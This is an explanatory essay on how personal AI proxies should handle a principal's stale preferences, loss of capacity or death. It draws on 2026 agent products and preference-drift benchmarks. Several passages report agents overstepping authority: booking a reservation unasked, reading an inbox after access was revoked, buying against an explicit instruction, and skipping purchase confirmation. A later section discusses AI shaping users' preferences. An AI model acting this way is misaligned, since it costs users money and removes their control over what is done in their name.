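# How personal AI proxies should act when their principal changes their mind or dies

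## What a personal AI proxy is and how its principal can leave it behind

A personal AI proxy is an AI system that acts, decides or speaks on behalf of one particular person. That person is the proxy's principal, a term from agency law. A proxy can serve its principal only by using a stored or learned estimate of what the principal wants, called its preference model. This model may be a list of typed instructions, a file of remembered details, a statistical pattern drawn from years of email and purchases, or all of these.

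A proxy differs from a search engine or an ordinary chatbot mainly in that it operates inside the user's own accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes AI agents as account-level proxies that, once the user has authorised them, can read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages within the scope of the account holder's permission. Computer scientists call such systems "agents", which can wrongly suggest that they are agents in the legal sense, whereas "proxy" leaves their legal status open. As the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, an AI system cannot be a legal agent because it has no legal personality and cannot form agreements or hold property.

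Marta, an invented principal, lives alone. Her proxy orders her groceries every week, answers her routine mail, makes a monthly donation to a charity she picked, and keeps a record of her wishes about medical care. She entered some of the information it needs when she set it up, and it gets the rest from her corrections, past orders and old letters.

### Acting, predicting and speaking

Marta's proxy does more than one kind of job. When it orders groceries or sends the donation, it acts for her, and the order or payment goes through. If a nurse asks whether Marta would accept a feeding tube and the record holds no answer, the proxy can only predict her choice, and someone else has to decide what to do with the prediction. When it answers a letter in her name, it speaks as her, and the reader may well think Marta wrote the reply herself.

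The personal agents that companies released in 2026 mostly carry out tasks for their users. Meta's September press release, *Introducing Muse*, describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, books travel and negotiates for its user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. OpenAI's rival, dots, followed three weeks later. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reports that the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it can do alone, and the dot works in the background until it needs the user's attention. Google's Gemini Spark can use saved passwords and the accounts a person has already signed into in Chrome, although *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) notes that sensitive actions still need the person's approval. By November, Gemini was also phoning businesses for users in all but five US states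 and paying by card, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

These products build models of their users' preferences during use. According to OpenAI's announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), the longer someone works with a dot, the more it learns about their preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work. Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once. The user can tell Muse to forget those details, but has to remember that it has them.

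Systems built only to predict are closer to research prototypes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes ACPAgent, a system built on a language model to stand in for a patient in advance care planning, in which people decide ahead of time what treatment they would want. In four workshops, participants trained ACPAgent to be their own proxy and then discussed the experience. Two in five of them could not identify a trusted person, which suggests one reason such a system might appeal. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) concerns a more everyday use. Its researcher interviewed people while developing a description of each person's preferences, and planned to compare the agent's answers to a survey with the person's own. The researcher also planned to have the agents trade surplus solar power in a simulated local energy system. According to the paper's subtitle, taking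 part in the design may lead people to trust the result too much.

The proxies that go furthest in speaking as their principal are what Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, call pre-mortem AI clones. These copy a living person's personality, way of deciding and style of communication, and may draft documents, attend virtual meetings or manage online interactions on that person's behalf. Methuku and Myakala distinguish them from generative ghosts, which other people build after someone's death, from whatever traces remain, to speak as that person. But a clone can keep running after its principal dies, as they acknowledge, and it then speaks as a dead person even though nobody set out to build a ghost.

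A single errand can involve a prediction, speech in the user's name and an act, all within seconds. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes how an agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, figure out what the user might want to say, and send the reply. If the agent stopped at the prediction, the user could still discard it.

### Evidence and authority

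Before a proxy takes any step on its own, it has to work out what the principal wants and whether it may still act for her. Her instructions, habits, corrections and passing remarks are all evidence of what she wants, and the proxy can be more or less confident in its conclusion. Whether it may act depends on its authority, meaning its permission to act for the principal. Marta gives that permission for some purposes and not for others, and she can withdraw it, which is called revocation.

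Engineers' descriptions of these systems keep the two apart, perhaps unintentionally. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit account of a preference model. At each time step *t*, the system observes a context *x*ₜ and the user's behaviour in it, *o*ₜ. From all these pairs it infers *z*, the relatively lasting part of the person, which consists of their values, style of deciding and attitude to risk. A separate store, *K*, holds the person's particular knowledge and experience. The system chooses an action based on the current context, *z* and *K*, and a further condition keeps the learned identity within a set distance of the user as both change.

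These formulas have no term for permission. Wu and colleagues separately stipulate that users can revise their goals and revoke delegation at every level of autonomy, including the highest, where people mainly audit results afterwards, resolve disputes and update policies. If the user dies, the observations stop, but new contexts keep arriving (a bill, a letter, the usual day for the grocery order), and the formula still returns an action for each.

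A proxy can still have authority to act when its evidence of what its principal wants is out of date. Suppose Marta gives up meat and tells her friends but not her proxy. The proxy, which still has her full permission to order food, orders chicken. Its preference model contains a stale preference, one that was once correct but no longer is. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar financial case, in which a user has told the system to buy, but the market moves and the purchase would now push the portfolio past the user's chosen exposure limit. They would have the system pause the order and seek a decision.

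A preference model can also be wrong from the first day because of what the principal chose to tell it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses users who decide strategically what to reveal to the AI that represents them in a group decision. The AI then represents the preferences its principal found it useful to declare, which may differ from her actual preferences.

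A proxy can also lack authority when it has good evidence of what its principal wants. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, relays press reports about an assistant called Instinct. The investor Jason Yeh asked it to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. He presumably wanted dinner somewhere, but he had not given it permission to book. Another user received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account. The summary may have been accurate and even useful, but she had withdrawn the access it depended on.

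Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes how an agent can make a purchase its user has forbidden. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The same user approved a standing authorisation weeks earlier, so the agent's software can still present a valid access token, which is data that a shop's system treats as proof of permission. The shop accepts the token and completes the sale, while the instruction not to buy stays with the company that provides the agent. An agent's access, meaning what its software can technically do, can therefore exceed its authority and outlast it. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable manner, but revocability is of little use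 to a principal who can no longer revoke anything.

A proxy's evidence about what its principal would want and its authority to act for them diverge most when the principal dies. On the day after Marta's funeral, her proxy may still have an excellent model of her. It could predict which of two charities she would have preferred, or how she would have answered her cousin, as well as it could a week before. But however accurate its predictions are, the proxy no longer has a living principal to act for.

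A prediction that Marta would give permission, however reliable, is not permission, because only she can give that. A proxy does need its preference model to interpret the permissions she has given, since it has to estimate what she meant by them. *Agents Aren't Agents* summarises the legal rule for humans: an agency relationship arises when the principal indicates that the agent is to act and the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. Even a neighbour who knows exactly which car Marta would choose is not allowed to buy it with her money unless she has authorised him.

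*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports an online survey of 289 US adults across 45 scenarios from everyday life and work. Participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should do and where humans should keep authority. In their open-ended answers, they leaned towards having the AI do a substantial part of the task while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. Because the survey used scenarios, it shows what people say they want, but not whether they would tolerate a month of approval requests.

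### Three conditions of the principal

The approval steps in Muse, dots and Gemini Spark all depend on someone being able to answer. A principal can leave her proxy behind in three ways, each of which undermines this differently. She may be capable but changed, alive without capacity, or dead. An unanswered request doesn't show which of these is true, or whether she is just on holiday.

Suppose first that Marta is well and has changed her mind. She wants to support a different charity, or wants her letters to sound less formal, and has not realized that the proxy has no record of this. The preference model no longer matches her preferences. The proxy can still correct it by asking her, since her answer settles the matter, and she can revoke the proxy's authority if she would rather do the job herself.

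The remaining practical difficulty is noticing the change and asking at the right moment, because a proxy that asked about everything would save Marta no effort. Wu and colleagues express this trade-off as a score, *U* − *λP*. Here *U* is the value an agent delivers after its running costs, on a normalised scale, *P* is the burden of oversight relative to doing the task without the agent, and *λ* is the weight on that burden. Each question to Marta raises *P*, so by this measure a question is worth asking only if the mistakes it prevents would have lowered *U* by more than the question raises *λP*. That will often rule out a question about the brand of rice, but may well justify one about the charity.

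Loss of capacity is harder. Capacity is the ability, in law and medicine, to understand and make a particular decision. If Marta develops dementia, she may still talk, have likes and dislikes, and answer the proxy's questions. Suppose she now says she wants the donation doubled, or refuses a treatment that, according to her record, she would accept. Her reply is still evidence, but it may not settle the matter as it would have a few years earlier. Her earlier instructions may conflict with it, and a relative or doctor may also have a say in the decision.

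So the proxy can ask Marta and still not know what to do, because her answer no longer settles the question. She also can't be relied on to supervise the proxy. She may approve whatever appears on the screen, or fail to notice that an order has gone wrong, and then an approval step meant to protect her does little. Capacity depends on the decision, so she may be able to choose her dinner but unable to weigh up an operation on the same afternoon. A proxy that handles both would have to treat her "yes" as final for dinner but not for the operation.

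After Marta dies, the proxy can no longer ask her what she wants. Her preferences have stopped changing, so no new change of mind can make the preference model outdated. But nobody can now correct the errors it already contains, or say what she would have thought about later events, such as a merger between her charity and one she disliked. Other people may know a good deal about her, but their testimony does not have the standing of a reply from her.

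Her death also affects the proxy's tasks differently. No one needs the groceries anymore. The donation might still support something she cared about, but the money for it is passing to someone else. A cheerful reply to a friend who has not heard the news would deceive the friend, even if it matched Marta's tone. Most of the medical record is no longer useful, but any wish it contains about organ donation becomes relevant only now.

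## Stale preference models and when to ask again

Marta's proxy ordered chicken because its record still listed her as someone who eats meat. Formally, the principal has a true preference state *M*ₜ at any time *t*, which the proxy cannot observe, so the proxy relies on an estimate, *M̂*ₜ. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) models personalisation as a long series of rounds. In each round the agent receives a request, looks at what is available (such as a shop's catalogue), consults *M̂*ₜ and acts. The round scores 1 if an agent that knew *M*ₜ would have acted differently and 0 if not, so a good proxy keeps its total score low.

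How fast errors accumulate depends on how the principal's true preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a list of values, one for each preference, which stays the same until a life event changes some of them. Under this assumption, an entry about meat goes from correct to wrong on a single day, and the proxy has no record of which day. The longer the proxy goes without an update, the more likely it is that the day has already passed. If every life event has the same chance *q* of changing a given entry, and the events are independent, then after *n* events the entry has changed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 10%, this probability passes one half at the seventh event.

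A stale entry is harder to deal with than a missing one. If Marta has never mentioned coffee, the proxy finds no entry and can ask her. But suppose she once said she liked chicken and has since changed her mind. The proxy then finds an answer with nothing to mark it as old. Liang and colleagues call an agent in this position "confidently wrong".

The proxy can also miss a change that Marta did reveal, either because it fails to retrieve what she wrote or because it fails to infer what her words imply. If she wrote to a friend in March that she had stopped eating meat, and the proxy orders chicken in April, a better search of her mail would fix this. But if she wrote only that she now spends her weekends at an animal sanctuary and can't walk past a butcher's window, the proxy could have that letter open and still order chicken, because the letter contains no statement about her diet. The proxy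 would have to infer that its old entry about her diet no longer holds.

### How often life events change preferences

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how much their everyday preferences changed. Participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences about matters such as food, daily rhythms, risk and planning, and they predicted their own later ratings. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

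The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six linked ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by an average of 3.64 points, enough to turn a mild liking into a clear dislike.

That percentage depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one point, 69.6% of events qualify, and with four points only 6.6% do. A one-point change may only mean that someone can't remember whether she put 5 or 6 last time. A three-point change is harder to explain that way, though some of it would probably have happened without the event. The calculation excludes cancelled and postponed events, so there is no comparison with people whose plans fell through.

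The sample is also unusual. All but one of the participants who gave their ages were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The events were experiences people had planned for themselves, which excludes most bereavements and diagnoses. The true rate for a retired widow could be well above or below 17.5%.

Even so, more than four in five events did not produce a shift of this size and breadth, although the participants had picked out the preferences most likely to be affected. A proxy that replaced an entry after every event in its principal's life would usually discard a correct one. A life event is a reason for the proxy to doubt what it has stored, and it can often settle the doubt by asking.

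### Why better memory does not fix the problem

Li and colleagues built their benchmark to separate failures of retrieval from failures of inference. Their program generates fictional users. After a life event, it changes some of a user's preferences with a probability of 15%, which is within the range found in the human study. Language models then write six months of matching conversation, about 4,300 turns per user. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes express it.

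One invented user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she wants to be comforted with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she wants step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for encouragement. The model under test has to pick which of five replies suits her best. All five fit the moment, and one is the kind of story she would have liked in September.

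The benchmark contains 4,245 such questions about 360 users, and in 59% of them the preference has changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, the outdated answer would account for 25% of them. It accounted for 29.2% on average and more than 25% for every model. Every model also did worse on questions where the preference had changed.

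These differences are fairly small. The tested models' accuracy was already below 28%, and it fell by only 2.7 percentage points on average when a preference had changed, so much of their error had other causes. The excess of outdated answers also came almost entirely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of three models used to generate them. The outdated option accounted for 38.2% of errors on o3's questions, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two generators' questions, which is about what an even spread of errors across the wrong options would give.

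A later test of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, provides better evidence that inference is the weak point. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This cut the median amount of text from about 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 5,300. If the models' only problem had been finding the evidence in a long history, their scores should have risen.

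| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Notes the model had written from the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

When given only the relevant conversations, Astra gave the outdated answer 38% of the time, more often than the right one. Adding a single sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. As a check, the researchers replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox. This barely changed Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Argon's gain may have had nothing to do with the new preference.

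Search tools do not help because they retrieve text that resembles the question, and a conversation about a fire does not resemble a request for encouragement before a debate. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same amount of text at random would have found it for 22.1%. Replacing the full history with the ten best-matching turns lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. Searching by meaning did slightly worse.

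Memory tools fail at an earlier point, because a model that does not detect that the fire has changed what its user wants will not record the change. Mem0, a product that condenses conversations into stored memories as they arrive, barely changed GPT-4.1's score, which was 19.9% with it and 19.3% without. The note-taking agents in the table had instructions to record any preference that changed and why, but they did worse than when they reread the conversations.

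The benchmark uses simulated users, which limits what it can show about a real proxy. A language model decided that these events would change this woman's preference from stories to plans, and the scoring treats that decision as fact. For 60 questions, three people read the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. But real people do not always change as others expect, and someone who has just lost a restaurant might want stories even more than before.

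Li and colleagues also made the questions hard by keeping only the 9.4% of candidates that all five models they tried got wrong without the history. This is how a model can score below chance. When they kept every question that at least three of the five had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a proxy would get Marta's groceries wrong, but they do show that a model can have all the evidence in view and still not draw the conclusion.

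### Learning from questions and corrections

Since current models infer such changes unreliably, a proxy needs some way to hear about them. PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), the system that Liang and colleagues built, takes in feedback both before and after it acts. It keeps a store of short notes about each user, in ordinary language, and a round goes like this:

1. The agent receives a request, such as to bring the user's favourite drink. It looks at what is available and searches its notes for anything relevant.
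2. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user and stores the answer before it acts.
3. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
4. If the result is wrong, the user says so. A language model checks whether the remark contains personal information worth keeping (a "thank you" does not) and condenses it into a note.
5. The system finds the most similar note already in the store. If the two are similar enough, the model rewrites the old note to include the new information. If not, the system adds a separate note.

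In an invented example, an agent asks a user called Kate what she likes, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the agent brings Coke, she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but her preference has changed to coffee, and the agent finds out only because she objects.

Liang and colleagues prove that asking beforehand is not enough to handle such changes. If the agent asks only when it is unsure, and its notes always appear to settle the matter, it never asks. What it sees before acting is the same whether or not the user has changed her mind, so its errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. If the user corrects it after each mistake, it makes at most one mistake for each of the *K* changes, however large *T* is.

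Questions still help where the notes have gaps. Suppose a fraction *γ* of the *T* rounds is ambiguous, and the agent asks *k* questions in each of those rounds. If each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among *m* answers, the expected number of errors in those rounds is proportional to *γT*/*m*ᵏ. With four possible answers to each question, two questions cut the errors to about a sixteenth.

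The proof applies to agents that ask when they notice a gap. It doesn't cover a proxy that asks on a schedule, or whenever it learns of a life event, even though its notes look complete. Such a proxy could catch a change before its first mistake, which matters a good deal if that mistake would be a bank transfer.

The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users: 40 who wanted things fetched or put away in a home or office, and 20 shoppers. The agents learned each user's tastes and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' tastes, let the agents learn again and gave them a final test. The table shows the success rates in the final test.

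| Agent | Household and office tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory with both (PAHF) | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household and office tasks, the agent that could only ask questions beforehand ended up performing worse than the agent with no memory at all. It had written confident notes, stopped asking, and kept acting on the old preferences. Corrections recovered most of the lost performance, and adding questions then raised the final score by only half a point in one setting and 3.4 points in the other. Questions helped more at the start, when they spared new users a run of wrong guesses.

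The simulated users reliably reported the agent's mistakes, but real principals will not always do so. Marta will notice a chicken in her fridge, but she may not notice for a year that her monthly donation is going to a charity she no longer likes. Until she does, the proxy receives no correction to learn from.

### Recognising doubt without acting on it

To ask at the right moment, a proxy has to treat some of its stored preferences as doubtful. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) classify a stored preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence overrides it. They showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and had them choose the kind of reply they preferred.

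When the preference was established, annotators chose a reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time and a question less than 5% of the time. When it was uncertain, only 8.5% of choices favoured going ahead. Most of the other choices were split almost evenly between checking whether the old preference still held, asking an open question and offering a range of options. When newer evidence had overridden the preference, 26.2% favoured switching to the new one straight away, but 44.6% favoured some kind of question. People apparently like to be asked even when the assistant has good reason to think it knows the answer. However, the annotators judged one dialogue at a time, so their choices may not reflect how annoying repeated questions become.

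Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, could recognise when to ask about a preference and could ask when told to, but they seldom decided to ask on their own. Offered four replies, two of them acceptable, they chose well 85.4% of the time. When they wrote their own replies, they took an acceptable approach in 83.1% of cases with an established preference, but in only 36.9% with an uncertain one and 47.9% with a revised one. Their usual mistake was to keep using the old preference. When the researchers told a model which approach to take, it took that approach in 95% of turns.

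Better prompts did not fix this. Instructions and worked examples tended to make the models more cautious overall, so they handled doubtful preferences a little better and settled ones a little worse. Training helped more. In four smaller open models, ordinary reinforcement learning brought the share of replies with an acceptable approach to 55.5%. The share rose to 65.5% when Dey and colleagues also rewarded the model for internally choosing the approach that people had preferred in that situation.

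*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 users whose histories derive from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions over 30 days. Of the 1,554 sustained interests traced, 77% continued to be supported by the user's new activity, 13% faded, 8% were emerging and about 1% were short bursts. Most of what a proxy knows may therefore be safe to use for a month, as far as clicks and viewing times reveal what people want.

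The benchmark also tests whether a system still relies on interests that have naturally ended, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 did so in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a running summary it had written about the user. The rate was 51.4% with facts retrieved by Mem0, and 37% to 40% for coding agents that searched the raw records. A retrieved fact about a cruise matches a question about holidays just as well after the cruise as before it.

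Other tests in the same benchmark have an agent inspect a user's accounts, with no request to answer, and decide whether to interrupt. In one case the user asks about a train to Newark while her calendar shows a flight from JFK. The systems scored only 8% to 13% on preventing mistakes of this kind. Where there was no reason to interrupt, scores for staying silent ranged from 42.5% to 89.4%. A proxy built on these systems would often fail to ask a question when it should, and some versions would interrupt needlessly.

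*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on errands much like those Marta's proxy runs. The agents order deliveries, buy from local businesses and arrange travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appear, disappear or shift between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in this May study, succeeded about half the time on average, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only a third of the tasks. The Claude models' average fell from 46.0 to 27.4 on tasks that required the agent to notice that it lacked information and get it from the user or the environment.

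When Chen and colleagues also gave the agents the users' true preferences, the Claude average rose only to 51.2. The users were simulated and a language model did the grading. Newer models would probably do better. Still, the result suggests that keeping a preference model current removes only part of the error, and that an agent can ask the right question and then mishandle the answer.

### When a question is worth the interruption

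A proxy can use a simple rule to decide whether to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the relevant preference is stale, *L* the loss if the proxy acts on it and it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the principal. Acting without asking costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, assuming that the answer settles the matter. The proxy should therefore ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *c*/*L*, so the higher the stakes, the less doubt it takes to justify a question.

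The human study offers a rough way to estimate *p*. Suppose that since Marta last confirmed her shopping list and her charitable giving, she has moved to a smaller flat, joined a choir, taken a long trip and started volunteering. If each event independently has a 17.5% chance of changing her preferences, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.825⁴, or about 54%.

This is the chance that some cluster of related preferences has moved. The chance for any single preference is lower. In Li and colleagues' data, an event that changed preferences moved 2.61 of the six linked ratings on average, so any one rating had a chance of about 0.175 × 2.61/6, or 7.6%, of moving in a given event. Over four events, that chance rises to about 27%. The higher figure applies when the proxy is deciding whether to check in with Marta at all, and the lower one when it is about to act on a particular entry.

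Suppose Marta values the attention an interruption takes at $2, and an unwanted pack of chicken costs her $3 in waste and annoyance. Even with *p* at 54%, the expected loss is $1.62, so the proxy should place the order without asking. Suppose she also left an instruction to give $2,000 to a particular charity at the end of the year. If she would now regard that money as wasted, the expected loss is $1,080 with the higher estimate of *p* and $540 with the lower one. If she would think only half of it wasted, the lower estimate still gives $270, so the proxy should ask in every case. With $2,000 at stake, any *p* above 0.1% justifies asking, even if nothing has happened in her life that year.

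Small standing orders need more care, because their losses add up until someone notices. Marta would see the chicken when it arrived and cancel the next one, but a $20 monthly donation to the wrong charity could run for a year and cost her $240. With *p* at 27%, the expected loss is about $65. A payment she never sees is therefore worth checking sooner than a grocery item of the same price. Groceries can also be high-stakes. If the possible change is a new nut allergy, *L* is enormous and the proxy should ask about the biscuits.

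The calculation is simplified in several ways. Life events are not independent, since a move often brings a new routine and new friends, and some events change preferences more than others. The 17.5% comes from young people's planned experiences over two-week intervals. The proxy also has to know that the events happened. A stale preference does not always lead to a wrong act. If Marta likes chicken less than she used to but still cooks it on Sundays, the usual order may be fine.

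The rule also works only if Marta reads the question and answers it correctly. If asking reveals the change only with probability *r*, the condition becomes *r* × *p* × *L* > *c*. Frequent questions raise *c* because each one irritates her more, and they lower *r* because she is more likely to approve without reading. A proxy can lower *c* by grouping its questions, for example by mentioning the chicken in a message about the donation. Instead of asking first or acting without notice, it can also announce a payment a few days ahead so that she has time to stop it.

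Some harms are hard to value in dollars, such as her embarrassment if the proxy sends a letter in a tone she no longer uses. The rule also covers only when the proxy should check for a change, not whether it should follow the change it finds or how it should predict her wishes if she can no longer answer.

### Expiry dates for stored preferences

An expiry date applies the same rule in advance. The proxy may act on an entry until *p* reaches *c*/*L*, and after that it has to ask. For the chicken, *c*/*L* is two thirds, which *p* reaches after 14 events at 7.6% per event. For the $2,000 donation, *c*/*L* is so small that the proxy always has to ask. Two preferences that Marta recorded on the same afternoon can therefore need very different expiry dates.

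When a proxy should ask again depends on how fast a preference changes as well as on the stakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on AI agents that carry information from one session to the next. It cites evidence that people's attributes, habits and preferences change on different timescales, so no single rate of decay can keep a record current. A plan for a trip can expire on the day of return, while a dislike of crowds has no obvious expiry date. If everything in the record expired quickly, the proxy would keep asking about interests that, on Jiang and colleagues' figures, mostly persist.

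A recent date does not make an entry safe to rely on either. In one version of their benchmark, Li and colleagues asked about preferences the user had last expressed within the previous 14 days. The models still chose outdated answers, and they were 5.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. It would make sense to review an entry when its date arrives or when a relevant life event occurs, whichever comes first.

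The designer also has to decide what renews an entry. If the proxy counts each weekly order it places as fresh evidence that Marta likes chicken, the entry will never expire. Only something Marta says or does should renew it, such as an answer, a correction or a purchase of her own. Her silence is weak evidence that she was content with a delivery, and no evidence that she was content with a payment she never saw.

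When a preference expires, it is safer for the proxy to mark it as superseded, with the date, than to delete it. If the proxy erases the note that Marta likes chicken, it may learn the same thing again next week from a three-year-old email. Ding and colleagues point out that the memory store must then hold current and past values with their times. Many plain-text memories cannot do this, so they can retire an old preference only by deleting it. Ding and colleagues also cite a study in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they had recalled it, so the proxy still needs some mechanism that makes it obey the record.

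Benchmarks have given developers little reason to build agents that stop applying outdated preferences. Ding and colleagues observed in June 2026 that tests of preference handling rewarded closer adherence, and that none gave credit to an agent for rightly declining to apply an earlier preference. A developer who picks models by their scores on such tests will favour models that keep applying what users once said. The survey describes one way this can become dangerous. An agent that learns over many ordinary purchases that a user likes fast checkout can start skipping confirmation, treating evidence of what she likes as permission to buy.

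PersonaMem-v3, which appeared two months later, partly answers the complaint, since Jiang and colleagues mark systems down for relying on an expired interest. But that test assesses what the system writes in a reply. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about STALE, a benchmark for outdated memories. It tests whether an agent recognises that a memory is out of date, but not whether the agent then refrains from acting on it. The corresponding test for Marta's proxy would come on the first of the month, when the donation is due, her interest in the charity has lapsed and no other charity has taken its place. The proxy would pass if it sent no money and asked her what she wanted to do.

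## Which changes of mind a proxy should follow

Suppose Marta's proxy asks about the donation, and she replies that from now on she wants the money to go to an animal sanctuary. She has capacity, she means it and the money is hers, so the proxy should pay the sanctuary. But it also has to decide whether to tell her anything first and how much of its record to rewrite, and both depend on why she changed her mind. And if the proxy gave her the idea, her new preference may not justify what it did.

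### Why people change their minds

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of preference change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it. Life events and other people's influence can also change preferences. Most of these causes can produce a change that is hard for a proxy to handle, even when the principal is capable and sincere.

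A principal may change her mind because of false information. Suppose Marta reads that the director of her charity has been stealing and tells the proxy to cancel her donation, but the article was about another charity with a similar name. Only her beliefs have changed, not her aims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems that serve what a person would want if she were better informed. Taken literally, that standard would let the proxy keep paying a charity that Marta has told it to stop paying. It would be better for the proxy to tell her about the mix-up, and to cancel if she still wants it to.

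People can change their minds through reflection alone, with no recorded event to explain the change. For example, after months of thought, Marta concludes that she owes more to her struggling brother than to strangers, and she tells her proxy to end a donation she has made for ten years. The proxy has more reason to treat this considered conclusion as her settled view than a habit she had never examined, even though the instruction may look like a lapse.

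When a life event prompts a change of mind, the proxy can ask when to act on it. Suppose Marta's sister dies of a disease, and a week later Marta tells the proxy to give $20,000 to research into it. Grief doesn't make her incapable or insincere, though she may feel differently in a year. The proxy can point out that it could not get the money back and offer to pay in instalments, but Marta can still decide to send it all today.

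With drift, the principal may never have made a decision. Marta used to play the piano every evening and now never does. She may have lost interest, or she may still mean to get back to it, and her behaviour would look the same either way. The proxy should ask her before it cancels the piano tuner.

A change of mind is harder to handle when it is an adaptation to bad circumstances. The lift in Marta's building has been broken for a year. She has stopped going to concerts and now says, sincerely, that she doesn't care for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, point out that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them. The proxy should not buy tickets Marta doesn't want, but it should keep a record of her old preference and mention the concerts when the lift is working again. In the meantime, it might offer to write to the landlord.

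Finally, a new friend persuades Marta to give to an organisation he runs. His influence alone doesn't discredit her choice, since people get many of their best ideas from friends. It matters more whether he told her that the organisation pays him a salary. If the proxy knows about the salary, it can tell her.

The cause of Marta's change of mind doesn't entitle the proxy to overrule her in any of these cases. It does affect what the proxy should tell her before acting and how much it should infer about her other wishes. When the proxy itself caused the change, however, it is checking the effect of its own influence on her.

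### When the proxy helps to cause the change

The way a proxy asks a question can influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard the odds of survival rather than the equivalent odds of death. Its model of human–AI interaction therefore has separate terms for what a system does and for how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. A proxy that asks Marta whether she "still" wants to support her old charity may be nudging her away from it.

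Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Their *dynamic-reward* version, the DR-MDP, allows the reward function to change. It consists of

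⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩,

where *S* is the set of states, *A* is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule *T* gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. *R*_θ is the reward function she has when she is in cognitive state θ, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.

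If one plan is best under every θ the person could reach, the AI can follow it. If there is no such plan, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide whose evaluation counts.

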